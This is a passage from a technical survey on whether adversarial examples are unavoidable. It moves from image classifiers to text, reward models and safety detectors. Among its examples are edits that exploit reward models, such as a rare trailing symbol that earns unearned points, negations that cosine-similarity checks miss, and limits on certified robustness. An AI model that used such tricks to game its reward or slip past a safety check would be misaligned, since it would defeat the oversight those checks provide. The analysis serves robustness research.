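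The half-space figures partly reflect the metric, though. Suppose every pixel value were an independent normal variable with a standard deviation of 0.25, a standard example of concentration under Euclidean distance. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, an error region could expand from 5% to as little as 6.4%, about the same as for real photographs. Under Euclidean distance, however, the results differ sharply. At a distance of 0.98, any error region with 5% of the independent pixels' probability would expand to about 99%, whereas the 2019 method found a region in CIFAR-10 that expanded only from 5.12% to 6.56%.

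The CIFAR-10 estimates are also evidence against every individual class being concentrated, which matters because several of the theorems treat each class separately. An error region with 5% of all images must contain at least 5% of some class. If every class were concentrated at these distances, the expanded region would cover nearly all of that class, and therefore at least nearly 10% of all images. The estimates are only 6% to 7%.

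Neither method produces a usable classifier. Each finds a region of inputs where errors would do little harm. A classifier that erred only there would have to classify every other input correctly, and both papers leave open whether any training procedure could learn one.

### What robustness requires of the data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that robustness requires what they call concentration, meaning that nearly all of a class's probability lies in a set whose volume is exponentially small in the number of dimensions. This is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it localisation to avoid confusion.

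The theorem assumes that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. Suppose a classifier correctly labels all but a share δ of inputs, even after any change of Euclidean length up to b. Then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C · exp(−nb), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

A member of the class is safe only if it lies inside A and at least b from the edge. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about the volumes of sets, removing a layer of thickness b leaves at most (1 − b)ⁿ of A's volume. With 3,072 dimensions and b equal to 1% of the ball's radius, all the safe members must fit into less than one part in ten trillion of A's volume.

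People recognise photographs despite small changes, and Pal and colleagues infer from this that natural image classes are probably localised. Localisation is a weak condition, since an even spread over a ball of radius 0.99 would also meet it. It also doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small set.

Their second theorem also assumes that the classes are separated. Suppose at least 1 − δ of each class's probability lies in that class's set, and at most γ lies within 2b of the other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier with risk at most δ + γ under changes of up to b. It assigns each class the points within b of that class's set, except those also within b of another class's set.

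In their example on a sphere, one class lies within 0.1 radians of a pole, with every angle in that range equally likely. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class is infinite at the pole, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the sphere gives no guarantee for that class. A classifier with its boundary at 0.1 radians classifies every point correctly. A step of 0.01 can move only the outermost tenth of the first class across the boundary and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second.

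The example still depends on a perfect classifier. The second class covers nearly the whole sphere, so if the classifier misclassified 1% of it, the general theorem would again imply that almost every member is close to an error. Localisation makes the density bounds useless, but it does not by itself rule out concentration of measure.

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) extends the idea to attacks that change only a few pixels but may change them by any amount. According to the paper, localisation also determines whether a robust classifier exists in that setting. The proposed defence gives each class a box-shaped region, and the researchers had difficulty training it on anything more complicated than MNIST and a similar set of clothing images.

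Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues looked for localisation in larger images. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures labelled by their generator, and shrank each set to several resolutions. For each class, they measured the volume of a box that was aligned with the principal components and contained all the samples. For the seeds, the geometric mean of the box's sides was about 0.45 of a pixel's full range at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 by 96. At 0.45, the corrected bound for the cube gives no guarantee until the typical change per pixel is about half the full range. The attacks in their experiments typically needed changes of 1% or less.

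Measuring these volumes takes more samples than there are dimensions, and each seed class had only 300 photographs. The researchers therefore made at least 30,000 versions per class by rotating, cropping, compressing and otherwise altering the originals. They describe this as a numerical device and not a faithful sample of the class. A box around variants of 300 photographs may be much smaller than one around every photograph in the class, so the measured volumes are probably too low.

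They then attacked 192 networks with various architectures and defences. Networks became easier to fool as resolution rose, even though the theorems' assumptions appeared to fail. Between 64 and 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures. By contrast, enlarging the digits added no new detail and did not change the limit. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks.

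### The images that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the cause lies in the network. They studied the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence in the class passed 90%. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied.

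One of their measures is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal component. It equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction, and equals the full number of dimensions if the variation is the same in every direction. Another estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound when the true dimension is high.

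| Images | Measure | Natural images of a class | Images a standard network assigns to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | nearest neighbours | about 20 | at least 500 |
| ImageNet (150,528 values) | participation ratio | about 20 | over 130,000 |

Salvatore and colleagues summarize their CIFAR-10 result by comparing 20 dimensions with 3,060. This comparison mixes the two measures, but the gap is huge on either one. Most of the images that the network confidently calls cats look like noise to a person. A set that extends in nearly every direction also passes close to almost any image. In a simplified model, the researchers placed an ellipsoid at random in the space of CIFAR-10 images. As the ellipsoid's dimension rose from a low value to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random point to it fell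 from about 500 to about 50. For comparison, the average squared distance between two random points is 512.

The limit in the theorems depends only on the distribution of images and a network's base error. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from zero to over 70%. The sets of images that the more robust networks accepted had fewer dimensions, though even the most robust network's set had a participation ratio of about 250. The natural images were the same for every network, so they cannot explain these differences. In this account, high-dimensional geometry still matters, but through the space of all possible images, including noise, rather than the distribution of natural ones. Training can change the set a network accepts but not the distribution of natural images.

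The high dimension could be a result of the fragility rather than its cause, because of how the samples were made. The search starts from noise, and a fragile network becomes confident after only a slight change to it, so the samples are still almost pure noise and vary in nearly every direction. Either way, the problem is in what the network learned. Salvatore and colleagues think language models probably have a similar problem, with exponentially many gibberish sequences that make a given next token likely, but they measured only images.

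## Whether text is concentrated when distance counts changed tokens

The best-known theorems about images rely on the fact that a pixel can change slightly, for example by a hundredth of its range. Two tokens either match or differ, so the natural distance between two texts of equal length is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which their tokens differ. Concentration of measure still occurs under this distance, but the standard proof assumes that the tokens are independent, and tokens in text are not.

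### Independent tokens

Suppose that each position in a sequence of n tokens has its own distribution over the vocabulary, and that the token at one position gives no information about the others. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, proved that for any set S of such sequences

μ(S_b) ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n) / μ(S),

where S_b contains every sequence that at most b changed tokens can turn into a member of S.

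The proof adds one position at a time. Let f(x) be the smallest number of changes that turns x into a member of S. When a sequence gains a new last token, we can either keep that token and look for a member of S that ends in it, or change it, which adds one to the count, and look for any member of S. Talagrand shows that, with the better choice, each new position multiplies the bound on the average of exp(t · f(x)) by at most exp(t²/4), for any positive t. After n positions, that average is at most exp(t²n/4)/μ(S). Sequences far from S raise the average, so this limit also restricts how many of them there can be. Setting t = 2b/n gives the stated bound.

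The formula does not include the size of the vocabulary, so a hundred coin flips and a hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 get the same guarantee. The symbols also don't have to be words. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (Cherapanamjeri and Lee, 2024) uses a similar bound in which each symbol is a whole data point and the sequence is a data set.

Let S be the set of sequences a reward model misjudges, and suppose it contains 1% of all sequences. The bound guarantees that at least half of all sequences are within b token changes of S once exp(−b²/n) falls to 0.005, which happens at b = 2.30√n. For 99% of sequences, the distance is 3.03√n.

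| Length | Half of sequences are within | 99% of sequences are within | Half, if the symbols are fair coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 changes (24%) | 31 changes (31%) | 12 changes |
| 400 | 47 changes (12%) | 61 changes (15%) | 24 changes |
| 10,000 | 231 changes (2.3%) | 304 changes (3.0%) | 117 changes |

In the Gaussian image example, a change of 0.6% of an image's typical length was enough to reach an error from half of all images. The shares for text are much larger only because texts are short. In both cases the share is about 2.3/√n, where n is the number of coordinates or tokens. The image had 150,528 coordinates, and a text with that many independent tokens would need 894 changes, which is also 0.6%. For a reply of 100 tokens, the nearest error can differ in a quarter of the tokens under the theorem, which doesn't address whether a text changed that much keeps its meaning.

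The last column comes from Diochnos and colleagues' exact result for random bit strings. Suppose a classifier errs on strings of 100 bits that contain 38 ones or fewer, which are about 1% of all strings. A string with 50 ones is 12 changes from an error. By an isoperimetric inequality for bit strings, no other error region with the same probability leaves more strings at least a given distance away. The same construction works for tokens if the vocabulary at each position splits into two equally probable groups, with tokens from one group counted as ones. For such sequences, no general guarantee can be better than about 1.16√n. The figures in the second column, which use 2.3√n, are therefore at most about twice the best possible. A sharper version of the bound in Talagrand's paper gives 2.1√n.

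These guarantees also hold for edit distance, which allows insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. This is because the edit distance between two sequences of equal length is never greater than the number of positions where they differ.

### Properties that run through a whole text

Drawing tokens independently produces incoherent text. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not cover the distributions that generate images, voices or other data of practical interest. However, some kinds of dependence between tokens weaken concentration only slightly, while others destroy it.

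In a corpus that is half English and half French, turning an ordinary English text into one of the French texts means changing most of its tokens. If S is the set of English texts, which has probability 1/2, expanding S by a few dozen token changes adds almost none of the French texts. The concentration function α(b) therefore stays near 1/2 until b is a large part of the text's length, as it did for the two tight clusters. The general theorem requires a base error above α(b), so at short distances it applies only to a reward model that is wrong about half the time.

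A reward model that misjudges 2% of French responses and no English ones illustrates the failure. If half the responses are in each language, its base error is 1%, as in the table, but a typical English response of 10,000 tokens is thousands of changes away from any error rather than 231.

Kontorovich (2018) gives the simplest form of this example in *Metric and Mixing Sufficient Conditions for Concentration of Measure*. The first symbol is a fair coin flip and every later symbol copies it, so the only possible sequences are all zeros and all ones, which differ in every position. The proportion of ones is always 0 or 1, although its average is 1/2. With independent flips, it would almost always be close to 1/2. Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008) remark in *Concentration inequalities for dependent random variables via the martingale method* that such counterexamples are trivial to construct without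 independence.

Language is an extreme case, but topic, author, format and level of formality can have the same effect if they influence tokens throughout a text. The size of the effect depends on the text's length. Suppose that half of a corpus consists of legal documents in which 5% of the tokens are legal terms, and that the other half contains almost none. A 400-token text from the second half would need about 20 changes to contain as many legal terms as a legal document of the same length. That is fewer than the 47 changes in the table, so the difference in topic does not contradict the guarantee for independent tokens. A 10,000-token text would need about 500 changes, more than twice the 231 in the table.

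The gap between the two groups grows in proportion to the text length n, whereas the guarantee for independent tokens grows only like √n. With a 5% difference in vocabulary, the gap overtakes the guarantee at about 2,100 tokens. If topics consistently differ in vocabulary, the share of tokens an attacker must change stops shrinking as texts get longer, so the reason for expecting longer texts to be more vulnerable no longer holds.

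One can sometimes still use the theorem by applying it to each group separately, as the work on concentric spheres did for each sphere. English responses might be concentrated among themselves, and so might French responses. But the argument then works only for groups in which the reward model makes errors, and one cannot tell from the overall error rate which groups those are. Dividing the texts further by language, topic, author and format makes each group more uniform, but it also makes it more likely that some groups contain no errors.

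The same reasoning gives a practical test using any count that one changed token can alter by at most one, such as the number of digits in a text. If at least half of the texts contain at most 10 digits and 2% contain more than 110, then α(100) is at least 2%, because 100 changes cannot turn any text in the first group into one in the second. The general theorem then guarantees nothing at a distance of 100 when the base error is 2% or less. Such a count can only show that a collection of texts is not concentrated, since some other property might separate the texts better.

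### What concentration requires of dependent tokens

Mathematicians have extended concentration to dependent symbols by using mixing conditions, which limit how far one symbol's influence reaches. Kontorovich credits Katalin Marton with what may be the first inequality of this kind for Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. According to *Concentration without Independence via Information Measures* (2023), Marton used transportation-cost inequalities, and Paul-Marie Samson extended some of the results to a wider class of processes. Dohmatob later applied the same kind of condition to classifiers.

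The version by Kontorovich and Ramanan applies directly to Hamming distance. Once the first i − 1 tokens of a text are fixed, each choice of token i leads to a distribution over everything from a later position j onwards. Let η(i, j) be the largest total variation distance between the distributions for two choices of token i, over all possible beginnings and all pairs of tokens. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it is 0 if the choice of token i makes no difference from position j onwards, and 1 if the text from position j onwards always reveals the choice. Let M be the largest value, over all positions i, of 1 plus the sum of η(i, j) over all later positions j.

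Now let φ be any function of the text that changes by at most 1 when one token changes. Their theorem is

P(|φ − average of φ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / (2nM²)).

To apply the theorem to errors, let φ be the distance from a text to the nearest error. Since φ is zero with probability ε, the base error, the theorem implies that its average is at most M · √(2n ln(2/ε)). With 10,000 tokens and a base error of 1%, this bound is about 326 changes if the tokens are independent, since M is then 1. It is 651 if M = 2 and 3,255 if M = 10. Kontorovich and Ramanan point out that the constants are not the best possible, but the bound still grows in proportion to M. If M grows as fast as √n, the bound becomes a fixed share of the text.

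For a Markov chain, M is small if each token's influence on later tokens fades quickly. If the next-token distributions after any two tokens are at most θ apart in total variation, then M is at most 1/(1 − θ), which is 2 for θ = 0.5 and 10 for θ = 0.9. This bound is large for text, where θ is close to 1 because the next token is nearly always "Kong" after "Hong" and almost never "Kong" after most other tokens.

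In the two-language corpus, the first token may be "The" or "Le", and the rest of the text is in the same language. Every η(1, j) is then close to 1, except perhaps at the last few positions, so M is close to n and the theorem guarantees nothing. The same happens when an opening token settles the topic, because η compares the entire remainder of the text. A thousand words are usually enough to tell a contract from a recipe, even if a single word is not.

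The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be far too strict. Suppose the first half of a text consists of independent tokens and the second half repeats the first. With 10,000 tokens, M is 5,001, because each token in the first half determines the one 5,000 positions later. But the space is still concentrated. The text has 5,000 independent tokens, and altering one of them changes two tokens in total, so half of the texts are within 326 token changes of an error.

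Marton's condition, as Kontorovich and Ramanan restate it, handles this case better because it measures how many other tokens have to change when one token does. It pairs the two possible continuations as closely as possible and takes the average Hamming distance between them. For the repeated text, this distance is two positions, counting the altered token. For the legal corpus, if the first token settles the topic, it is about 5% of all positions, which again becomes too many as texts grow longer.

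### How slowly correlations fade in text

These coefficients are worst cases over all possible beginnings, so nobody can measure them from a sample of text. Researchers have instead measured mutual information, the number of bits that one symbol reveals about another. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2016) proves that mutual information decays exponentially with distance in any Markov chain that can get from every state to every other and does not cycle. The same holds if an observer sees only the chain's outputs, not its states. If the chain cannot leave the part of its state space where it starts, as with an author who picks a language and keeps to it, the mutual information can level off at a positive constant.

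In English and French text, Lin and Tegmark found roughly power-law decay, which is much slower than exponential decay. Some of the long-range signal in their data came from text other than ordinary prose. Poems seemed to dominate it in the French collection, and HTML-like markup seemed to dominate it in the Wikipedia sample.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the measurement on much larger collections in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, using roughly a billion pairs of characters at each distance. In C4, a filtered collection of web pages, the strong correlations between nearby characters die out within 5 to 10 characters. The remaining mutual information falls off as distance to the power −0.12 over at least a hundredfold range of distances. At that rate, a tenfold increase in distance reduces it by only 24%. In the Markov chain that Lin and Tegmark plot for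 comparison, going from 10 to 100 characters would reduce it by a factor of about three million. In Wikipedia, the mutual information was lower and seemed to fall off more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters.

The amounts are tiny, but small correlations add up when they all have the same sign. Suppose one token in ten is a digit. In texts of 10,000 independent tokens, the number of digits would have a standard deviation of 30 around its average of 1,000. If every pair of positions instead had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 300. That correlation amounts to only about 0.00007 bits of mutual information per pair, yet it increases the spread tenfold. Changing one token changes the count by at most one, so the count could not vary this much if the distribution were concentrated at distances of order √n.

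For weak dependence, mutual information is proportional to the square of the correlation, so the C4 exponent of 0.12 corresponds to correlations that fall as distance to the power −0.06. If the correlations kept the same sign and the trend continued, the spread of such a count would grow like n^0.97, almost in proportion to the length of the text. A power law with a mutual information exponent above 2 would still let the spread grow like √n, because the correlations would add up to a finite total, but the measured exponent is far below 2.

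The slow decay may reflect the mixture of pages in C4. Two distant characters are correlated if both depend on the page's topic or format, even if neither influences the other. Scheibner and colleagues discuss such a model, in which a hidden variable shared by the whole text selects one "bag" of words from many, and a reader gradually works out which bag it is. Each bag might then be concentrated, in which case the theorem would apply to each bag separately. They add that predictions keep improving with more context, out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off in C4. For the model to fit, the words within one bag would have to carry very little information, less than half a bit per character.

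The more common explanation, according to *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026), is that language is hierarchical. Lin and Tegmark show how this can work with a toy grammar that repeatedly replaces each symbol with several new ones. Symbols far apart in the finished text are still related through a common ancestor, and their mutual information decays with distance as a power law. A different choice near the top of this tree of replacements can alter whole passages, as the choice of language does. Applying the theorem to each topic separately would still leave choices of this kind lower in the tree, such as what a section is about.

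Correlations between pairs also miss dependence that involves many tokens together. *L2M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) constructs two families of Gaussian distributions in which dependence between pairs decays the same way, but the information that one half gives about the other grows very differently. It also uses a language model with 405 billion parameters to estimate this information in old books and Wikipedia, where it grew as a power of the passage's length over thousands of tokens. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tests how well four language models predict short spans in long documents from contexts of increasing length. More distant text kept improving the predictions at every length measured. Earlier theoretical work cited in that paper implies that no Markov chain with a fixed, finite memory can produce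 such a pattern indefinitely. The theorems for Markov chains that forget quickly therefore cannot be applied to long documents as they stand.

But the amount of information shared between two halves doesn't determine whether text is concentrated. The text that repeats its first half is concentrated, even though its halves share as much information as possible. In a two-language corpus whose tokens are otherwise independent, the halves share exactly one bit, whether the text is English or French, and concentration fails completely. These measurements give little support for assuming that text meets the standard conditions for concentration. The evidence against concentration itself is that counts vary too much from one text to another, and this evidence is strong for a large mixed corpus.

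### Responses from one policy to one prompt

In RLHF, a reward model usually scores responses that one policy wrote to a given prompt, so we can take μ to be the policy's distribution over responses to that prompt. Language and topic are then mostly fixed, and correlations measured across millions of web pages may be a poor guide to the variation that remains.

Responses can still fall into large groups that differ in many tokens. A policy might answer a borderline request 90% of the time and refuse it 10% of the time, with little wording in common between the answers and the refusals. Taking the answers as S shows that α(b) is at least about 10% at short distances, so a base error of 1% is too small for the theorem to apply. If all the errors are in answers, the refusals can be far from every error. Responses can divide in the same way when some solve a problem by algebra and others by a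 diagram, or when some are lists and others are paragraphs.

Even without such divisions, a policy may make few real choices. Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context gets longer, a larger fraction of the tokens in web text become almost perfectly predictable. They note that other researchers have also seen near certainty about the next token in text written by language models.

Suppose that the prompt and the policy fix 380 of a response's 400 tokens, and that each of the other 20 is an independent, even choice between two tokens. Talagrand's bound then depends on those 20 tokens, not all 400. It guarantees that half of the responses are within 11 changes of an error, but two random responses differ in only 10 places on average, so the guarantee is useless. The exact result for bits lowers the 11 changes to 6, which is still 60% of the average distance between two responses. The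 corresponding figure for the Gaussian images was 0.4%.

Nearly certain positions also count for little. Talagrand's analysis of symbols with two possible values implies that, to a first approximation, a position with probabilities p and 1 − p counts as 4p(1 − p) of an even choice. A token that the policy picks 99% of the time counts as about 0.04 of an even choice, so 400 such tokens count as about 16 even choices.

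In this example, every response is within 20 token changes (5% of its length) of every other. If any response the policy can write is an error, then every response is within 20 changes of an error. This follows from the similarity of the responses and would hold even in a space without concentration. The nearby error also gives an attacker nothing that ordinary sampling would not, because it is one of the policy's own responses.

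The theorem gives a stronger result for longer outputs. If a chain of reasoning has 20,000 tokens and the same proportion of free choices, 1,000 positions are free, and half of the outputs are within 73 changes of an error. This again assumes that the choices are independent, but in a chain of reasoning an early choice often determines much of what follows. The number of free choices also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the policy picks less likely tokens. A low temperature makes outputs repetitive and leaves fewer free choices.

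None of the measurements described here estimates α(b), for a corpus or for a single prompt. Researchers have searched image data sets for the error region that expands least, and in principle they could run the same search on sampled responses. Sampling from one policy on one prompt takes little compute. Choosing which regions to search would be harder, because half-spaces and balls have no obvious equivalent for text. The search could start with regions defined by counts of particular kinds of token.

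### Errors that are close without concentration

Reward models could still be vulnerable to small changes even if text is not concentrated. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues gives concentration as a sufficient condition for this vulnerability, not a necessary one. It needs concentration because it covers every possible error region, including the one farthest from other inputs. A trained reward model has one particular error region, and nothing in its training places its errors as far as possible from other inputs.

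In the two-language corpus, a reward model might misjudge 1% of the English texts and 1% of the French ones. If each language is concentrated on its own, almost every text is close to one the model misjudges, although the corpus as a whole is not concentrated.

A more damaging case needs no assumption about the distribution. Suppose a reward model gives ten extra points to any response that ends in a certain rare symbol. Then changing the last token to that symbol gives any bad response, in any language, ten points it should not get. If ordinary responses never end in that symbol, these errors add nothing to the base error, and no concentration theorem could have predicted them.

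## What "nearby" can mean when text is judged by meaning

With a base error of 1%, the bound for independent tokens implies that half of all 400-token texts are within 47 token changes of a misjudged text. That many changes can easily turn sound medical advice into dangerous advice, and a reward model should then lower the score.

### Two requirements that pull against each other

The argument for unavoidable adversarial inputs needs a distance with two properties:

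1. Texts are concentrated under it.
2. At the distance where the theorem places an error, the correct judgement is still the same as for the original text.

These two conditions are hard to satisfy together. Suppose that 70% of responses are good and 30% are bad, and that no good response has a bad one within distance b. Expanding the set of good responses by b then adds no bad ones, so α(b) is at least 30%. The general theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues requires a base error above α(b), so it would cover only a reward model that misjudges more than 30% of responses, which is worse than calling every response good. The conclusion holds even if some good responses have a bad one within b, as long as the good responses with no bad one within b make up at least half of all responses.

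Treating each class separately again solves the problem. If concentration holds within the class of bad responses and the model overrates some of them, then nearly every bad response is close to an overrated one. Both responses are bad, so the second requirement is met automatically. But the overrated response might have nothing in common with the original except that both are bad. Whether it counts as a version of the original depends on what the distance measures.

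One could try to design a distance that fits the correct judgement perfectly. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. They proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. A developer with an aligned distance for responses and one labelled example of each class would already have a perfect judge, because the nearest example would always give a new response its correct label. The argument about adversarial inputs requires only that responses a small distance apart have the same correct judgement.

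### Counting tokens and edits

The most common distances for text fail the second requirement on very short examples. In the table below, each word or code symbol is one token, and the drug is in fact safe.

| Original | Changed version | Edit distance | Correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug is safe" | "The drug is not safe" | 1 | changes |
| "The drug is safe" | "Taking this medicine does no harm" | 6 | stays the same |
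| a program with the line `if age >= 18:` | the same program with `if age < 18:` | 1 | changes |
| a program that uses the variable `total` 40 times | the same program with the variable renamed | 40 | stays the same |

The false sentence is much closer to the original than the paraphrase is, and the broken program is much closer than the working one.

Hamming distance, like edit distance, can be small between texts with opposite meanings. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ in one token, so both distances are 1. Counting characters instead of tokens doesn't help with this pair, since only one letter differs. Hamming distance can also be large after a small edit. It compares texts position by position, so inserting "not" near the start of a long reply shifts every later token by one place and makes nearly all positions differ. Edit distance counts this as one insertion.

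Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that someone attacking an image classifier can keep a change imperceptible by making only small changes to the pixel values, but someone attacking a text classifier has no easy equivalent. They cite the developers of one token-replacement attack, who reported that 56.5% of their attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. Changing a few characters is usually less likely to change the meaning, because readers take the result for a typing error.

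How badly edit distance fails depends on the task. It suits a classifier of news topics better than a judge of medical advice, because a few edits rarely change what a news story is about. Even for news topics, provable robustness is limited. In *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) calculated an upper limit on how much one character edit can change the gap between a classifier's score for its chosen topic and its score for any other. Dividing the gap by this limit and rounding down gives a number of edits that cannot change the answer. On a standard collection of news articles, the classifier was correct and their method could prove that no single edit would change its answer for 38.80% of articles. For any two edits, the figure was 13.93%.

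### Embedding distance

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers. Developers often compare two texts by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. Ideally, two texts with the same meaning would have nearly the same vector however they are worded.

Embeddings often place a sentence very close to its negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two long sentences about grants. One says that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the problem to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and ignores negation.

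In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a text still means the same thing. One deployed check compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the similarity falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that broke the meaning, and the lowest similarity score among them was 0.832. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and scored 0.9608. The check did even worse on changed quantities and on edits that weakened "must" to "should" than it did on negation.

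Frias attributes this to the way people write. A writer usually reverses an instruction by changing a word or two, but restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In the audit's examples, token overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and about 0.06 for faithful rewrites, where 1 means both texts use the same set of tokens. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the faithful rewrite did.

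Better embeddings can, however, capture some of the change in meaning that negation causes, although differences in wording easily obscure it. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had equally high overlap, the two best of nine embedding setups gave the paraphrase the higher similarity in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The sets were small, with ten pairs per condition and one annotator.

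These audits test only the second requirement, not whether texts are concentrated under embedding distance. For some embeddings, that concentration follows from concentration under Hamming distance.

### Which distances inherit concentration

Suppose that a new distance d′ is never more than L times the Hamming distance, for some constant L. Any text within b token changes of a set S is then within L·b of S under d′. The expansion of S by L·b under d′ therefore contains its expansion by b under Hamming distance, and has at least as much probability. Since this is true of every S,

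α′(L·b) ≤ α(b),

where α′ is the concentration function for d′. The new distance inherits the concentration of Hamming distance, with all distances multiplied by L. Edit distance is the simplest case, with L = 1.

The smallest L that works is the largest distance, under d′, between any two texts that differ in one token. This is because changing one token at a time can turn any text into any other of the same length, and by the triangle inequality the distance between the two texts is at most the sum of the distances covered by each step. The triangle inequality holds for the angle between two vectors and for the straight-line distance between them, but not for 1 minus their cosine similarity.

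A simple embedding is the average of the vectors for a text's words. If each word vector has length 1, replacing one of n words moves the average by at most 2/n, so L = 2/n. For texts of 10,000 independent words and a base error of 1%, half of the texts are within about 0.046 of an error, on a scale that runs up to 2, so concentration under this distance is strong. But replacing "now" with "not" moves the average by at most 0.0002, so a text with the opposite message can be about 230 times closer than the error the theorem guarantees.

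The same thing happens with any distance that gets its concentration this way. If changing one token can reverse what a text deserves, the reversed text lies within L of the original. The inherited bound places an error within about 2.3√n · L, which is larger than L whichever distance is chosen. So for such texts, the inheritance rule cannot supply a distance that meets both requirements. A distance might still meet them if texts were much more concentrated under it than the rule implies.

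Suppose that the distance between meanings is 0 for paraphrases and 1 for texts that give opposite advice, with everything else in between. Changing one token can then move a text the full distance from 0 to 1, so L is 1. For 400-token texts, the inherited bound places an error within a distance of 47, which is uninformative because no two texts are more than 1 apart. Meanings may still be concentrated, but evidence about tokens cannot settle whether they are. Someone would have to study the distribution of meanings directly.

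### How many changes a verdict can survive

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, put a limit on how large a safe distance in tokens can be. They consider requests that are harmful because of information at certain positions. Let K be the smallest number of positions whose information someone would have to remove for the request to stop being harmful. Removing it changes the correct verdict, so the verdict cannot be constant for all texts within K substitutions. If R is the largest number of substitutions that always leaves the correct verdict unchanged, then

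R ≤ K − 1.

They call this the Human Bound. In their example, a request is harmful only because it names both a harmful action and a target, so K is 2 and R is at most 1. In "The drug is not safe", replacing "not" with "now" reverses the claim, so K is 1 and R is 0.

The researchers compared this bound with what they could prove about safety detectors, which label requests as harmful or harmless. Their method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a request with some tokens randomly replaced and averages the detector's output over the copies. Two requests that differ in only a few tokens can produce many of the same copies, which limits how far apart their averages can be. They use this limit to calculate a certified radius, a number of substitutions that provably cannot make the detector miss the request.

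A detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 substitutions on 50 harmful requests when each token of the request had a 10% chance of replacement. The researchers also estimated K for each request by hand, and K − 1 averaged 2.12, so the guarantee covered almost as many substitutions as the correct verdict did. The guarantee relied on a very sensitive alarm threshold of 0.000046 for the average output, or roughly one alarm in 22,000 copies. In six test cases, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average radius to zero.

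A second result, an average radius of 6.41 token substitutions, comes from a different setting, with a detector built on Llama-3-8B. The researchers left the first ten tokens of each request untouched, appended a padding string 20 times, and gave every token after the first ten a 25% chance of random replacement. The radius covers only substitutions within that region, and it does not mean that the detector withstands any added text of six tokens. With a 50% chance of replacement, the average radius rose to 11.47. At 100% it was infinite, because random replacement then erases everything in the region, including whatever an attacker changes.

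Chen and colleagues conclude that counting token substitutions "does not fully align with the semantic topology of language". The same problem applies to the theorems. If the tokens in a 16-token request were independent, it would take up to 10 changes to reach an error in half of cases, but the hand estimates suggest that about three changes are typically enough to remove the harmful meaning.

Repetition makes a verdict harder to change. When the researchers repeated each request five times, their estimate of K − 1 rose from 2.12 to 14.60, because an editor would have to alter every copy. The verdict on a long reply that keeps returning to its main point could also survive many edits. But K would have to be at least 48 for the correct judgement of a 400-token reply to survive any 47 changes. In most replies, fewer changes would be enough, because altering a dose, a date or a "not" would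 change the correct judgement.

### Errors of excessive invariance

The Human Bound applies to correct verdicts, so a detector's certified radius can exceed it if the detector still flags a text after the harmful content is gone. A large certified radius can therefore be evidence of a mistake. For example, if a reward model provably gives the same verdict on every text within one token of "The drug is safe", it must be wrong about either that sentence or "The drug is unsafe".

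Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. In a sensitivity error, the model's answer changes although the correct answer stays the same, as with the altered peacock. In an invariance error, the correct answer changes but the model's answer stays the same. When a distance is misaligned, no radius prevents both errors. A radius of zero around "The drug is safe" leaves the paraphrase in the table unprotected. A radius of six edits covers the paraphrase, but the model would also have to accept "The drug is not safe".

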